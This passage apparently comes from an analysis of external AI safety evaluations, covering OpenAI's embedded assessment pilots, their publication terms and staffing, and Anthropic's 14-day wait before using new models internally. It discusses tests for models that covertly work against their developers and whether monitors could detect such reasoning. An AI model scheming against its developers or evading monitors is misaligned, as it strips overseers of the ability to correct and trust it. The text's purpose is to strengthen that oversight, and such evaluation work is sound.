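Two months after Altman's pledge, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four organisations. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

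| Organisation | Subject | Size or length | New elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people, four months | Yes, tests that try to provoke such behaviour |
| Goodfire | The model's internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Not reported | Not reported |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second assessment of monitoring | Not reported | Yes, experiments on checkpoints from that run |
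| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Mainly a review of existing tests |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, contact with researchers, and computing power for Apollo's own tests. This is far more access than Apollo had for Claude Opus 4.6.

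Charnock and colleagues had found no case in which outside evaluators tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire's researchers will now study the internals of one, but they will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

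Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. Apollo can therefore tell readers where there are gaps, which most earlier agreements did not allow.

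NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilots as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. According to EconoTimes, Transluce acknowledged that its own pilot did not offer such access. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was running the pilots without being forced to, but thought they fell short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

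Apollo had said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the agreement. OpenAI had described the access as a first stage, so the two sides may partly disagree about what comes later. But a developer still controls the test if it can interpret the scope after the testers arrive.

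### More effort or more information

Apollo's pilot is large, at 24 person-months of staff time (six people for four months). A team of five with the European code's 20 business days would have about 5 person-months, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came to about 6. Divided equally among the four claims, Apollo's time is 6 person-months per claim, still more than METR's guidelines for a small team would require.

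If Meinke is right about the scope, the same people will examine much less. They could then study one part of one training run very thoroughly, perhaps as thoroughly as OpenAI's staff did. Elicitation effort would increase only for that part, and Apollo could not conclude much about whether the finished model subverts its developers.

The pilots add little to tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so none of the four organisations is assigned to test how much a model could help someone work with a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack. SecureBio and Irregular, which specialise in those questions, are not among the four. The pilots therefore do not widen the margin of a biology test that has too few days or attempts.

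For the questions the pilots do address, information may be more useful than effort. The proof-test analogy compares testers with later users, but a model that subverts its developer does so without a user's help. The relevant measure is the number of chances the model has to misbehave, and no test can include more of them than ordinary use does. Evidence for Apollo's third claim, about internal use, can come from records of what models did. Like a crane's service history, these records can reveal faults that a proof test missed, but only if somebody wrote the faults down.

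Information can also improve capability tests indirectly. An evaluator inside the company can learn which scaffold gives the best results, read the transcripts of failed attempts and ask why staff abandoned a promising method. METR previously had to rely on OpenAI's written assurance that the company knew of no drastically better technique. An embedded evaluator could check such an assurance. Reading the transcripts might show that the developer's own elicitation was weak, with far less work than repeating the tests would take.

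The benefit of access depends on whether evaluators can follow up on what they find. At Anthropic, METR had a lot of information but hardly tested any models. Its terms at OpenAI are better for this, because within the chosen training run it can set its own priorities and alternate between searching records and running elicitation experiments. An evaluator who finds a suspicious transcript can then try to reproduce the behaviour the same week.

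Apollo Research concedes that outsiders will probably never match a developer's knowledge of its own training runs. But it argues that outside evaluators can build expertise in AI scheming, which a single developer has little commercial reason to do, and use it at several companies. This requires several companies to give them access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, based on how far auditors have to take the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Embedding evaluators at the company moves a test up this scale, even if it adds no effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

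### A minimum wait before internal use

Employee-like access does not by itself give testers any time. A developer can use a new model for the company's research as soon as training ends, while evaluators are still setting up their first experiment. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws on testing, embedded evaluators and the speed of AI development, and announced a 14-day waiting period at Anthropic. During the 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

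According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the 14 days are an experiment and much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The table shows what a tester could do in each period, using the earlier example of 50 tasks, 10 million tokens per attempt and a connection busy half the time. The upper bounds are for a task at which every attempt failed.

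| Period | Working days | Attempts per task, sole use | 95% upper bound, sole use | Attempts per task, shared by four | 95% upper bound, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait) | 10 | 20 | 14% | 5 | 45% |
| 28 days (European code) | 20 | 40 | 7% | 10 | 26% |
| 30 days (maximum in the American order) | 21 or 22 | 43 | 7% | 11 | 24% |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 43 to 64 | 86 to 130 | 3% to 2% | 22 to 32 | 13% to 9% |

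A tester with sole use of the connection for 14 days would learn almost as much as one who shared it for 60. Giving testers their own connection could therefore achieve about as much as making the wait four times as long, without causing any delay. But a longer wait would also let testers revise their scaffolds more often, and 60 days would give them enough time to build a new test if the first results were puzzling. Apollo did not have enough time to do this with Opus 4.6.

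Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that once AI is improving itself, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous levels of capability. Fourteen days for each would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Both object to the wait as a way to buy time to solve alignment. Two weeks is short but not absurd for giving testers a first look at a model before it starts helping to build its successor.

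The terms of Anthropic's announced wait matter more than its length. The wait restricts one use of the model but does not itself give testers access. If external testers receive the model on the tenth day, they have four days to test it before the wait ends. The wait also starts when training ends, so it would not have stopped an incident like the one at OpenAI, which arose earlier in development. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, presumably on the basis of its own tests, so a model might not trigger the wait if those tests fail to elicit its full capabilities.

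Another weakness of a fixed period is that it ends whether or not the testers have finished. Amodei's first essay described pacing as giving companies adequate time to make their models safe and third-party evaluators time to confirm it. A wait that ended only when evaluators had finished an agreed set of tests would fit that description better. It would give developers a reason to raise rate limits and hand over working scaffolds, since every obstacle to testing would delay their own research. But it would also put heavy pressure on testers to finish quickly, especially if the developer could choose a faster tester next time.
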